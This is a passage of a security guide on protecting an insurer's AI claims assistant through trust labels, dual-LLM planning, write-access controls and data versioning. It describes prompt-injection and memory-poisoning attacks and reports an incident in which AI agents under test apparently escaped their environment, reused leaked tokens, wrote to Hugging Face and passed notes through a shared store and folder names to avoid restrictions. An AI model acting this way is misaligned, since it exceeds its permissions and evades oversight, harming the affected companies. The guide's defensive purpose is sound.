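More precise labels slow this down. The insurer can label each field of a claim separately, so that a web page quoted in the notes does not lower the tier of the policy number. It can also start each new claim in a fresh conversation, which keeps the text of earlier pages out of the model's input. Costa and colleagues mention another approach, in which software identifies the inputs that influenced a response and regenerates it from those inputs alone. If the web page is not among them, the new response can have a higher tier.

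When the assistant needs information from the web page, a person has to check that particular item and give it a higher tier, which is called a reviewed upgrade or endorsement. For the headlamp, a handler could look up the car's identification number in the manufacturer's recall service, confirm the web page's conclusion, and record "no recall" as a tier 2 fact. The assistant should then decide again using only the price, the wiki rule and the handler's entry. Raising the tier of the old decision would be a mistake, because other text on the page may have influenced it.

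The record of an upgrade should include the exact text, its hash, the reviewer's name, the evidence, and an expiry date. If the text changes, the upgrade no longer applies. The reviewer also has to see the same text as the model, including anything a browser would not display. Upgrading a single fact is safer than upgrading a whole page.

Reviewing data can take less work than approving actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email with a list of ten tasks. If the user endorses the email, the assistant can carry out all ten without asking the user to approve each one. But a user who misses a malicious task in the list has approved it along with the rest.

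### Separating data from instructions

Labels become more useful when the part of the system that chooses actions never reads untrusted text. Suppose a handler asks the assistant to summarise a public repair guide and email the summary to a customer. An ordinary assistant reads the guide before deciding what to do next, so it may obey a hidden instruction in the guide to send the claim file to another address.

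One solution, known as the dual-LLM pattern, divides the work between two language models:

1. A planner reads the handler's request and decides on the steps: fetch the guide, summarise it, and email the summary to the customer.
2. The software stores the guide under a name, such as "document 1", and the planner sees only that name.
3. An isolated reader, which has no access to email or other tools, summarises document 1.
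4. The software stores the summary under another name and sends it to the address in the customer's policy.

The hidden instruction may spoil the summary, but it can't change the steps or the address, because the planner never reads it.

This protects the choice of actions better than the data used in them. If the planner has to take an address or a bank account number from an untrusted document, an attacker can put a false one there. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, deals with this. CaMeL's planner writes its plan as a short program. As the program runs, CaMeL records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each action, CaMeL checks these records against a policy to decide whether to allow it. The insurer could require, for example, that bank account numbers come from the customer's policy file, but let the text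 of an email come from anywhere.

A list of permitted tools offers less protection than a policy that also checks who may read the data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an assistant is allowed to send email, a planted instruction can make it send sensitive data in an ordinary-looking message. The additional check can block that message.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, works in a similar way but lets the planner open an untrusted document. Opening one lowers the trust level of everything the planner does next, as in the headlamp example. The planner can also send the isolated reader a question with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. FIDES records how much information such an answer can contain, and a policy may allow a yes-or-no answer where it would block free text.

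The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted instructions. FIDES blocked every attack when it had suitable policies, but some attacks succeeded when the policy checks were turned off, so hiding documents from the planner was not enough. When both systems had to obey the policies, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a simple assistant using GPT-4o, and 16% more using o1.

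### Tasks lost to the policies

Kolluri and colleagues report that assistants with policies like those in FIDES and CaMeL complete up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks than an unprotected assistant, because the policies also block harmless actions.

They argue that this comparison is unfair. In practice, companies rarely let an unprotected assistant send messages or make payments without asking a person first, and those approvals take time too. The researchers therefore counted how many tasks each design completed without any approval, and how many approvals it needed in total when a person was available. They also built a new version of FIDES called Prudentia, whose planner knows the policies and can plan around them. These are the results with the model o3-mini:

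| Design | Tasks completed without approval | Approvals needed for all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple assistant, approval for every important action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Simple assistant with labels and policy checks | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

The argument is convincing for an insurer that would otherwise have a handler approve every payment. It is weaker for an insurer that would otherwise let an unprotected assistant work alone, because that insurer would notice only the lost tasks. Prudentia's advantage over FIDES also varies by model. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals (19.2 instead of 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% instead of 75.7%).

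Asking for fewer approvals may also make each one more reliable, because people who see too many requests start to accept them without reading them. Kolluri and colleagues did not test this, and assumed a person would always stop a malicious action.

### Adaptive attackers

Many defences against planted instructions train a model to ignore them or use a second model to detect them. These can work against known attacks but fail against an attacker who keeps adapting until one succeeds. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which a combination of two such defences failed against every attack, and 12 others were about as easy to defeat.

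Policies based on data origin have an advantage because clever wording may persuade a model but does not change where the text came from. In their 2026 experiments, Kolluri and colleagues ran Prudentia on WASP, a set of 84 test cases on simulated versions of Reddit and the programming site GitLab. Planted instructions diverted a simple assistant in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and the model, but never diverted Prudentia. This was a limited test because the attacks followed two fixed templates, and the assistant only had to post a comment or vote for a post, which it could do without reading any untrusted text.

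The protection therefore depends mainly on the design, which assumes that the labels are right and the planner and tools are trustworthy. If an intruder edits a wiki page and the page keeps its tier 2 label, every check will treat the false text as tier 2. The policies also do not stop the model from misunderstanding a genuine document.

Mistakes in the software are another risk. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that CaMeL's plans, which are programs in a restricted form of Python, are hard to verify before they run. *CaMeLoT* aims to make checking them in advance possible with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events.

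### Combining sources without mixing them

A common objection is that separating sources defeats the purpose of using several. The assistant needs both the wiki and the list of recalls to decide the headlamp claim. RobustRAG would also have trouble with such a question, because no single passage contains the answer. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer and left the others to future work.

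They suggest splitting a complex question into simpler ones. The assistant could use the web page only to find out whether the headlamp has been recalled, use the wiki only to find out whether the insurer pays for recalled parts, and then combine the two answers. The web page could no longer affect how the assistant reads the wiki. But the final decision would stay in tier 3 because it would still depend on the web page.

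Even if the website can answer only yes or no, an attacker can get the headlamp paid for with a false "no". The insurer should accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source only if it can tolerate a false answer either way. For instance, it could let a web page delay a payment but never start one. A false report of a recall would then hold up an honest customer's claim until a handler looked at it, which is a smaller loss than a fraudulent payment and easier to put right.

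The objection is weaker for tasks whose steps don't depend on what the documents contain. Summarising a repair guide and emailing the summary takes the same steps whatever the guide says, so the planner doesn't need to read it. But a request to do whatever an email asks can't be planned without reading the email. Prudentia needed up to 2.5 times fewer approvals than FIDES for such tasks, but it still needed some.

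The model can also read some passages together. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, another version of RobustRAG lost seven percentage points of accuracy when it read each passage alone and none when it read them in groups of three, although larger groups weakened the guarantee. The insurer could group passages by trust tier, so that the model would read the wiki's deadline together with its footnote and text from the web in a separate group.

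## Controlling who can change the data

The insurer places its wiki in tier 2 because it assumes that employees wrote the pages. It can't rely on that assumption if an intruder, a faulty import program or a customer's email can also change a page. A write path is any direct or indirect route by which a person or program can change data that the system will read. The insurer has to find these paths before it can decide which to close.

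### Finding the write paths

The search starts at the assistant and works backwards. The assistant reads an index, one program builds the index from exported files, another exports those files from the wiki, and people and programs write to the wiki. At each of these stores, the insurer should ask:

- Which accounts can write here, counting every member of every group?
- Which programs write here, and where do they get their material?
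- Who can change those programs' settings or use their passwords?
- Who can replace the stored files directly, for example by restoring a backup?

It then repeats the questions for every place that supplies a program with material, until it reaches someone outside the company.

The answers should come from the permission settings, because employees tend to describe who is supposed to edit a page, not who can. A group called "claims team" may include people who changed jobs years ago. The insurer should also use the logs to list every account that wrote to each store in the past 90 days. Any account in the logs but not in the permission settings points to a path that the search missed. The logs can't replace the search, because they don't show paths that nobody has used yet.

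Program settings are easy to overlook. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a new routing rule can alter what goes into a dataset without any change to the sources or the training code. So an engineer who can set an import program to skip a folder can remove a claims rule without permission to edit the wiki. Cesarano and Monperrus also describe systems that record their own answers and users' ratings for later training. If the insurer did this, every handler who rated an answer would be adding to the training data.

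Outside suppliers often have more permissions than they need. The parts vendor delivers its table through an account on the insurer's storage. If that account can overwrite files, anyone who steals its password can falsify last month's snapshots as well as tonight's prices. The vendor only needs permission to add new files.

### Counting the wiki's writers

The wiki has 428 member accounts, which belong to 400 staff editors, 25 contractors, two import programs and an AI agent that files summaries of finished claims. Suppose the insurer asks its department heads who controls the claims rules. They name the head of claims and eleven colleagues who each look after a group of pages, but the permission settings list more than these twelve.

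| Write path | Accounts on the member list | Other people who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Editing pages in the browser | 425 | None |
| Program that copies policy wording from a document library | 1 | 15 people who can edit the library but have no wiki account |
| Program that copies repair bulletins from a shared mailbox | 1 | Anyone who knows the mailbox's address |
| AI agent that summarises claims | 1 | Customers, garages and anyone else whose text is in a claim file |
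| Direct access to the wiki's database | None | 8 support staff at the hosting company |

Even without the mailbox and the claim files, 451 people and programs can change the wiki, about 38 times the number of people who believe they control it. Six of the insurer's engineers, already counted among the 400 staff editors, can also write to the database, and a change they make there would not appear in a page's edit history. The insurer therefore needs to list the ways the wiki can be changed as well as the people who can change it.

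The mailbox is the most urgent problem. A stranger can publish a false repair bulletin through it without an account, because the import program publishes the text under its own name. Accepting messages only from known addresses would help a little, but senders can fake an address. It would be safer for an employee to choose which bulletins the program may import.

### What each control prevents

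| Control | The insurer's rule | Failure it prevents | Delay it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Contractors and programs can change only the pages they work on | A thief uses a contractor's account to change a claims rule | Up to a day when someone needs access to other pages |
| Separate rights to propose and publish | All staff can propose changes to claims rules, but only the twelve page owners can publish them | One employee's bad edit goes live unseen | A few hours |
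| Second-person approval | Page owners cannot publish their own edits | One owner's mistake or stolen account changes a rule | A few hours for owners' edits |
| Short-lived credentials | Each import program gets a new password for every run, valid for 15 minutes | A thief uses a copied password weeks later | Seconds per run |
| Append-only log | The wiki records every change in a place where nobody can edit or delete the record | An intruder or administrator hides a change | None |
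| Separate accounts for programs | No program uses an employee's account | A program has all of an employee's rights, and nobody can tell their edits apart | None after setup |

Approval takes the most work. At three minutes each, reviewing all 60 daily edits would take three hours. If only six of them affect claims rules, reviewing those takes 18 minutes. The assistant already waits a day before using a wiki edit, so approval within that day delays only staff who read the wiki directly.

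The approver has to see the exact text that will go live, and any later change should cancel the approval. The software should also check that the two accounts belong to different people. A second reader is still better at catching a suspicious edit than a misunderstanding that both people share. If both believe that the 60-day reporting deadline applies to every policy, neither will notice that the footnote about policies sold before 2024 is missing.

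Short-lived credentials are part of a broader approach called "just-in-time" access, in which an account receives rights for one task and loses them when the task ends (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026, *Who Governs the Machine?*). Under "zero standing privilege", the strictest version, a program has no access rights between tasks. An import program that runs once a night with a 15-minute password would have access for about 1% of the day. An intruder who controls the machine that runs the program can still copy a new password every night.

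### The LiteLLM release

The compromised LiteLLM release of March 2026 shows how attackers can avoid an approval rule by using another write path. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give the company's own account. They are LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, and they name three weaknesses:

- Tests, security scans and publishing all ran in one shared environment.
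- The passwords for publishing were permanent and available throughout that environment.
- LiteLLM had not pinned its security scanner to a particular version, so a compromised version of the scanner ran there and exposed the passwords.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the attackers appear to have uploaded two bad versions directly to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and that no malicious code reached the main copy of the source code. Requiring two people to approve every code change would not have stopped them. The insurer would have the same gap if it required approval for wiki edits but let its engineers change the database without approval.

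The accounts differ on how long the bad versions were available. Dholakia and Jaff say PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* gives times three hours apart. LiteLLM tells users to check anything they installed in a window of more than five hours, which is the longest period and the sensible one to use. Users who had pinned an earlier version were not affected.

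LiteLLM has since divided the work among four separate environments and started replacing its permanent passwords with short-lived ones. It needs both changes because a compromised scanner that shares an environment with the publishing step could copy even a short-lived password and use it before it expires.

### Exposed tokens

A token is a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password. Developers often mistakenly leave tokens in files they publish. Anyone who finds one has the same rights as its owner until it expires or somebody cancels it.

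In November 2023, researchers at the security company Lasso searched Hugging Face and the code-hosting site GitHub for exposed Hugging Face tokens. SecurityWeek reports that they found 1,681 working tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations. Of these, 655 had write permission. The researchers could have changed 14 datasets, according to The Decoder's *Lasso Security investigation uncovers major HuggingFace API token exposure*.

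Hugging Face tightened its rules after a separate intrusion in 2024. TechTarget reported that the company abolished tokens that belonged to a whole organisation, because they made it hard to trace who had done what. The company also expanded its search for leaked tokens and planned to replace general read and write tokens with "fine-grained" ones, which can be limited to particular repositories and actions.

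Leaked tokens are still common. Truffle Security's *Scanning 7.6 petabytes of AI training data for secrets* describes a 2026 scan that found 349 working GitHub tokens, 223 of which gave full write access to code repositories. These tokens are for code, so the figures can't be compared directly with Lasso's, but they show that people who collect training data also collect other people's credentials.

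For the image dataset, the insurer should ask the curators how many tokens can change the list, whether those tokens expire, and whether each is limited to that one dataset. An attacker who steals any one of these tokens could change the list. A signed manifest would limit the damage, as long as the curators store the signing key separately from the tokens.

### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

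In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) said the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Companies that get data from Hugging Face mainly need to know whether the agents altered any models or datasets there.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported access to some internal datasets and several credentials. It said the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). A later Hugging Face timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says that the agents also accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with the test, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

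OpenAI's first statement and its July updates did not address whether anyone had altered hosted data. OpenAI's technical report, released in August, gives more detail about what the agents wrote:

- In May, during unrelated training, agents used six exposed Hugging Face tokens in attempts to write to the site and created a repository there.
- On July 10, an agent found 14 more tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access, and shared the tokens with other agents.
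- Agents later uploaded files to public dataset repositories, including copies of private data.
- On July 13, agents changed a private repository of Hugging Face's source code, but the change was never merged or released.

According to these accounts, the agents wrote to parts of Hugging Face, but neither company reports that the agents corrupted a dataset that customers use. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, rightly warns that the absence of an unauthorised release doesn't prove that nobody had write access. Hugging Face's reconstruction covers only the roughly 17,600 actions the company could recover. If the insurer uses a dataset from the site, it can compare hashes of the current files with those of a copy it stored before May to find out whether that dataset was altered.

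Least privilege was missing at both companies. At Hugging Face, the programs that processed uploaded datasets had credentials that could be used to get into other internal systems. At OpenAI, many test programs shared one account on an internal store of software packages. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the remedy is the usual combination of least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of the accounts that programs use.

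But "short-lived" has to mean much less than a day. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A password that expired after 24 hours might still have been valid when they gained that access.

### AI agents as writers

Kurtz and Krawiecka cite an estimate that companies have more than 80 accounts for programs, including AI agents, for every human account. The insurer's wiki, by contrast, has 425 human accounts and three for programs. But the number of accounts doesn't reliably show who writes the content. If the AI agent files 40 summaries a day, it makes two thirds of the wiki's 60 daily edits.

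Ordinary import programs copy text, but the agent writes new text based on what it has read. A customer could claim in an email that the insurer always pays for a rental car, and the agent might include the claim in a summary as if it were a rule. The lowest-trust rule already covers how such a summary is labeled, but the wiki's permissions should enforce the same limit on the agent's account.

The simplest rule lets the agent propose pages but not publish them. Reviewing 40 summaries a day at three minutes each would take two hours. The insurer can avoid most of that work by storing the summaries in a separate folder that the assistant doesn't search. A handler who finds one useful can check it and ask a page owner to publish it.

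Agents can also make many changes before anyone notices. The actions that Hugging Face recovered took place over about four and a half days, an average of more than 160 an hour. The wiki should stop the agent's account after, say, 60 edits in a day, which leaves room for a busy day but limits how many pages need repair after a fault. This limit does not catch a small harmful change. Kurtz and Krawiecka note that a series of individually permitted steps can still add up to something nobody approved.

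### Memory and notes

Some agents keep a memory, a store of notes they write during one task and read in later ones. Anyone whose text the agent reads can therefore influence what it does later, possibly for a different person.

Suppose the claims assistant reads a garage's website while checking the price of a repair. The page contains a hidden instruction for AI systems to remember this garage as the insurer's preferred repairer. The assistant saves the note, and two weeks later it recommends the garage to another customer. The garage never had an account with the insurer, and the assistant's log shows only that the assistant read its own memory.

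The events at OpenAI before the breach show how readily agents can use a shared store as a memory, even if nobody designed it for that. OpenAI had given its agents a shared account to fetch software packages from an internal store, and the account also let them write to the store. On May 12, an agent that could not find a file left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents began to find such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI says the agents used the access they had been given and did not exploit a vulnerability.

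By May 26, information from the notes had helped other agents reach the internet, and in July an agent used the store to pass on the 14 Hugging Face tokens. The case shows that agents may act on notes from other agents whose work they know nothing about. It provides little evidence about how often deliberate memory poisoning would succeed, because nobody outside OpenAI had planted false notes.

In early July, OpenAI removed the shared account from new tasks and restricted what agents could do in the store, but agents then began leaving messages in folder names. The insurer's list of write paths should therefore include file names, comments, tags and any other field that one program can write and another can read.

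The list of who can change the data can also go out of date quickly. On July 20, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. An annual review of the source register would catch such accounts far too late, so the insurer should have a program compare the permission settings with the approved list every night.

Monitoring helps only if the people who see a warning understand it and can act on it. An OpenAI team noticed the notes around May 26. On June 27, staff investigating an alert traced it to the agents and decided the test could continue. In early July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not realise how significant the communication between agents was. The insurer should decide in advance who may suspend the agent's account, and let that person do so without first proving an attack.

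For its own assistant, the insurer could keep a separate memory for each claim, so that a note from one customer's case cannot affect another's. It could also allow lasting notes only when a handler types them, show their source whenever the assistant uses them, and delete them after 30 days. Handlers would have to repeat some instructions. They could also paste a customer's text into a note without noticing an instruction in it, so the insurer should check the notes periodically.

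### Sources that anyone can edit

Restricting write access also shuts out people who would correct mistakes. Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit most articles, and its editors undo many bad edits within minutes. They can do this because every article has a public history and restoring an earlier version takes less effort than writing a new one. If only a few hundred people could edit Wikipedia, attackers would find it harder to add false text, but honest errors would last longer.

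The insurer's wiki benefits less from being open. It has 40,000 pages and 425 human editors, or about 94 pages per editor, and most editors have other work to do. A false statement on a rarely read page could stay there for years. The insurer therefore has good reason to restrict who can edit the pages used to decide claims, as long as other employees can still report errors easily.

Suppose 20 employees a week read a page with a wrong deadline, and one in 20 notices the error and would correct it directly. The error would last about a week on average. If employees had to fill in a form instead, and only one in five of those who noticed the error did so, it would last about five weeks. An approval step that takes a few hours adds much less delay. The insurer should keep the edit button for everyone and send their changes to a page owner for approval.

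When the assistant reads Wikipedia directly, the insurer can't choose who edits the article. But the insurer can apply a holding period by using only a version that other editors have left in place for several days.

Wikipedia also restricts editing on some articles that attract vandalism or disputes, while leaving most others open. The insurer can similarly require approval for changes to claims rules while letting any employee correct the directions to the car park.

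## Keeping versions and fixing which one is used

Restricting write access doesn't help when the owner of a source makes the change. US agencies that edited their own health datasets in early 2025 were entitled to do so, but researchers who used the data still needed to know what had changed.

### Edits that nobody announced

Janet Freilich, a law professor, and Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine, examined these edits in *The Lancet*. *Secret changes to major U.S. health datasets raise alarms* (Dolan, 2025) describes their method. They selected every entry in three agencies' dataset catalogues with a modification date between January 20 and March 25, 2025, then removed duplicates and datasets that the agencies refresh at least monthly, which left 232. For each one they found an older copy, mostly in the Internet Archive, and used a word processor to highlight every difference in wording.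 They then checked whether the dataset's public change log mentioned the edit.

They judged that 114 datasets had potentially substantive changes. The agencies had changed column names or categories in 89 of these, and only descriptions or tags in the other 25. One table on veterans' use of health care had stayed the same for more than two years until its "Gender" column became "Sex" on March 5. Its modification date changed too, but its log still listed no changes.

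Galvin's figure of 15 acknowledged changes seems right. The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* gives the same figure. Dolan gives 25 but calls this less than one in seven, which fits 15 out of 114 but not 25.

The altered share of about half applies only to datasets edited in those two months, not to all federal health data. Freilich and Kesselheim had no earlier period for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether silent edits had become more common. According to The Journalist's Resource, the new wording made the labels more consistent in a quarter of the altered datasets.

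The study could find these edits only because someone else had saved old copies, and many datasets had no saved copies. It compared only the words, but a user who had kept a snapshot could also have compared the numbers. A snapshot also helps if the data disappears. Freilich's earlier research found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had removed 203 databases in three weeks.

### How versioning works

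The simplest form of versioning is a folder of dated copies that nobody can edit. Specialised tools save space and give each version an identifier that other programs can use.

Many of them rely on content-addressed storage, which files each item under a hash of its contents. DVC, an open-source tool for versioning data, uses the first two characters of the hash as a folder name and the rest as the file name, as DVC's *Internal Directories and Files* explains. Two identical files get the same address, so DVC stores only one copy. A changed file gets a new address, so it can't overwrite the old version. For a folder, DVC stores a list of the files and their hashes, then hashes the list. A small text file with this hash goes into Git, which programmers use to keep versions of their code.

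DVC supports only an old type of hash, MD5, in these text files. Researchers have known for years how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash, so a dishonest supplier could prepare a harmless file and a harmful one that DVC would treat as identical. The insurer should therefore also keep a manifest with SHA-256 hashes.

A commit records the state of a whole collection at one moment, with the time and the name of the person who made the commit. A branch is a name that moves to the newest commit each time somebody adds one. A tag is a name, such as "v2.3", for one particular commit. lakeFS, a tool that applies these ideas to large data stores, calculates each commit's ID from the commit's contents. Creating a branch in lakeFS copies no data, because the branch is only a pointer to a commit.

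Delta Lake and Apache Iceberg are formats for large tables. Every change to a table creates a new version, and users can query the table as it was at an earlier version or date, which is known as time travel. According to Databricks' *Work with table history*, the log of changes lasts 30 days by default, but a cleanup can delete old data files after seven. An insurer that found an error in a price table after three weeks could see who had changed the table but might be unable to read the old prices. Databricks advises against using this history as a long-term backup.

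Version numbers are also safer than dates. By default, Delta Lake takes a version's date from the modification time of a log file, which can change when somebody copies the file.

| Tool | What identifies one fixed version | What can still move or disappear |
|---|---|---|
| DVC | The hash in the text file | The text file on a Git branch, which changes with each new version, and the stored data if someone deletes it |
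| lakeFS | The commit ID | Branches, and objects that a cleanup removes |
| Delta Lake | The version number | The table's plain name, which always means the newest version, and old data files after a cleanup |
| Apache Iceberg | The snapshot ID | The table's plain name, branches, and snapshots that expire |
| Hugging Face | The full commit hash | Branches, tags, and old commits if the owner rewrites the history |

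A program that downloads a dataset from Hugging Face gets the newest version on the main branch by default, as Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* explains. Two employees who run the same program a week apart may therefore train on different data. They can specify a branch, a tag or a full commit hash instead, but only the hash fixes the content. Bandit, a program that searches Python code for security flaws, warns about downloads that specify a tag such as "v1.0" because an attacker can reuse an existing tag for malicious files, according to Bandit's *B615*.

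A commit hash doesn't guarantee that the data will stay available. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* suggests that owners of large repositories squash their history, which means merging many commits into one. The insurer should pin the image list by its commit hash and keep a copy of the list with its stored pictures.

### What the copies cost

Each night's price table has 200,000 rows of about one kilobyte, or 200 megabytes, so keeping a full copy every night takes 73 gigabytes a year. On an ordinary night only 1% of the rows change, which is 2 megabytes. Keeping one full copy and each night's changed rows takes 0.2 + 365 × 0.002 = 0.93 gigabytes for the year. The January revision adds 0.2 gigabytes.

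The saving depends on how finely a tool compares versions. DVC hashes whole files, so a single changed price makes it store another 200 megabytes, and the total stays at 73 gigabytes. Hugging Face splits files into chunks of about 64 kilobytes and stores only the chunks that are new. In a plain file, a chunk would hold about 64 rows of the price table. If the 1% of rows that change each night are scattered at random, about 47% of chunks (1 − 0.99^64) would be new, and the year would take about 35 gigabytes.

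If the changed rows were next to one another, the new chunks would take up little more than 2 megabytes a night. Row order therefore matters, and Apache DataFusion's *Parquet Content-Defined Chunking* recommends keeping the same order and file layout between versions.

If the insurer stores only the changes, a program rebuilding the table for the 300th night has to apply 299 sets of changes in order, and one damaged set can spoil every later table. Saving a new full copy each month would limit the damage and bring the total to about 3 gigabytes. But if storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month, even the full 73 gigabytes costs less than $1.50 a month, so the insurer should keep a full copy from every night.

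The pictures take more space, 300 gigabytes for 3 million pictures at 100 kilobytes each. The curators update the list twice a year. If 5% of the pictures in a release are new, DVC would add only 15 gigabytes, because each picture is a separate file.

### Four gaps and the hidden couplings

Even if the insurer keeps every version of every source, the assistant can fail when it combines versions that don't belong together. Cesarano and Monperrus include this problem in one of four gaps between AI systems and ordinary software: verifiability, versioning, observability and traceability.

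Verifiability means an outsider can check that a model is what its producer claims. Programmers can often rebuild a program from its source code and compare the result bit by bit. But two training runs on the same data produce different parameters, because small differences in the order of calculations add up over millions of steps. If the insurer retrained its adapter and got a different hash, this would not be evidence of tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest using hashes to check the steps that give identical results when repeated, such as preparing the data, and relying on signed statements only for the training.

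The versioning gap arises from hidden couplings, which are dependencies between components that no file declares. For example, an index works only with the embedding model that built it. If the insurer installs a new embedding model without rebuilding the wiki index, the software reports no error, because both models represent each text as 1,024 numbers. But the two models represent meaning differently, so the search returns passages that have little to do with the question. An adapter also needs the exact model it was trained on, and a prompt may depend on how one version of a model formats its answers.

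Observability means that an operator can notice a change in the system's behaviour and find which component caused it. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of a retrieval system whose answers get worse over two weeks, while its response times and error rates look normal. During those weeks, its operator rebuilds the index, tightens a safety filter and edits the prompt. Cesarano and Monperrus propose tagging every answer with the versions of all the components that produced it, then watching for shifts in the answers after each change.

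Traceability means that someone can list everything that went into a model or dataset and everything made from it. A SLSA attestation can list several inputs, so Cesarano and Monperrus seem to overstate their case when they argue that the attestation formats SLSA and in-toto can represent only steps with a single parent. They argue more convincingly that the record should include decisions, such as the test score a model needed before release, because a different threshold could have put a different model into service without any change to the data.

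A model that runs on its provider's computers is the hardest component to pin to one version, because the customer can't keep a copy. Cesarano and Monperrus cite research in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. OpenAI offered dated versions of GPT-4 at the time, contrary to their statement that customers had no way to select the older one, but it later withdrew them. A customer can therefore pin such a model only for as long as the provider keeps that version running. Cesarano and Monperrus propose a contract that commits the provider to particular versions, backed by cryptographic evidence of which one is in use.

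### A lockfile for the claims assistant

Cesarano and Monperrus propose a lockfile for the whole AI system, which would list the version of every component and state which components need each other. They don't specify a format. The insurer's could look like this, with each hash shortened to eight characters:

```
system: claims-assistant
release: 2026-10-07

base_model:
  version: 4.2
  sha256: 7c1e90af

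images:
  snapshot: 2026-07-01
  sha256: 2f96c4d7

adapter:
  version: 11
  sha256: e05b3d18
  requires: base_model 7c1e90af
  trained_on: images 2f96c4d7

embedding_model:
  version: 2.0
  sha256: a83d5e61

wiki_index:
  snapshot: 2026-10-06
  sha256: 51f7b20c
  cleaning_program: 3.1
  requires: embedding_model a83d5e61

prompt_and_settings:
  version: 27
  sha256: c94a1fe2
  tested_with: adapter e05b3d18

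parts_prices:
  snapshot: 2026-10-06
  sha256: 08bd67f3

live_web_pages:
  snapshot: none
  log: address, time, exact text, sha256
```

When the assistant starts, a small program recalculates the hashes and compares them with the file. It also checks the "requires" lines. If an engineer installs a new embedding model and updates only that entry, the requirement under "wiki_index" no longer matches, and the program doesn't start the assistant. This catches only the couplings that somebody has written down. The "tested_with" line is weaker. A hash can't show whether the same prompt would work with a new adapter, so the insurer would have to test that.

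The price table and the wiki change every day, so the insurer should have a program write a new lockfile daily. The assistant can then store the lockfile's hash with each answer instead of a long list of versions. At 32 bytes per answer, 10,000 answers a day would add only 117 megabytes a year to the log.

If a customer disputes an estimate from March, the insurer can find the lockfile for that answer, open the price table listed in it and see what the part cost that day. The insurer may not be able to reproduce the answer word for word, because the software and hardware that run a model can change its output even when the parameters stay the same.

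### Sources the insurer cannot pin

The entry for live web pages has no snapshot. For a few important pages, the insurer can create one by copying the page and letting the assistant read only the copy. For example, a program could fetch the list of safety recalls every hour and show a staff member what had changed. The assistant's information would then be out of date by an hour plus the time the review takes. But the insurer can't copy every repair guide that a search might find.

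For all other pages, the insurer has to rely on its log of each visit, which should include a hash of the text the assistant received. It can't rely on a later visit to recover that text, because the page's owner may have edited it, the website can show different text to different visitors, and the insurer's own software may have cut off a long page. The log should also include the page's original code, so that the insurer can check whether an instruction was hidden from human readers. The same approach works for other tools. If the assistant queries a manufacturer's database, the log should contain both the query and the reply.

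If the assistant reads 1,000 pages a day, each with 20 kilobytes of text, storing the text takes 7.3 gigabytes a year. Content-addressed storage reduces this because repeated visits to an unchanged page share one copy.

The assistant must not be able to search the log, or a planted instruction could take effect again months later. The insurer should also store the hashes in a separate append-only log, inaccessible to anyone who can edit the text.

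### Data the insurer has to delete

A snapshot is useful because nobody alters it, but the insurer may have to delete some of what it contains. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that an organization erase their personal data in many circumstances. A photographer may withdraw permission to use a picture. The image dataset might also turn out to include illegal material. LAION-5B held only links, but some led to illegal images, so anyone who had downloaded the pictures and kept a snapshot could have had those images on their own servers.

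Deleting an item from the current version usually leaves it in the old ones. According to Delta Lake's *Table utility commands*, a deleted row can remain in older files until somebody runs a cleanup, which is not automatic. On Hugging Face, squashing the commit history may not remove the data either. A reply in the forum thread *Will LFS related functionality come to hf_api?* says the function was meant to reduce the number of commits, not to delete earlier uploads.

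Retention rules can make the conflict worse. Apache Iceberg's *Branching and Tagging* shows how to keep one snapshot a week for a month, one a month for six months and one a year forever. This suits the price table, which contains no personal data. But in a customer table, a name in the yearly December snapshot would stay there permanently. A shorter limit helps but isn't enough on its own, because a company normally has to respond to an erasure request within a month.

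The best compromise is to keep personal data out of the snapshots. The insurer's export program can leave out wiki pages that contain customers' details. The lockfile can refer to a claim by number, while the customer's name stays in a separate database that the insurer can edit.

Where this is impossible, the insurer can encrypt each person's records with a different key and keep the keys outside the snapshots. Destroying one key makes that person's records unreadable in every snapshot and backup, without changing any stored file. This works only if no copy of the key survives, including in backups of the key store. The insurer should also ask its lawyers whether the regulator accepts this as erasure. Destroying keys is not suitable for illegal images, which the insurer has to remove completely after asking the authorities whether they need evidence.

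The insurer can delete a picture file and keep its hash in the manifest, with the date and reason for the deletion. In content-addressed storage, all versions share one stored copy, so one deletion removes the picture from every version, though not from any separate backups. The other 2,999,999 pictures still match the original manifest, and the download program can reject the deleted file if it appears again.

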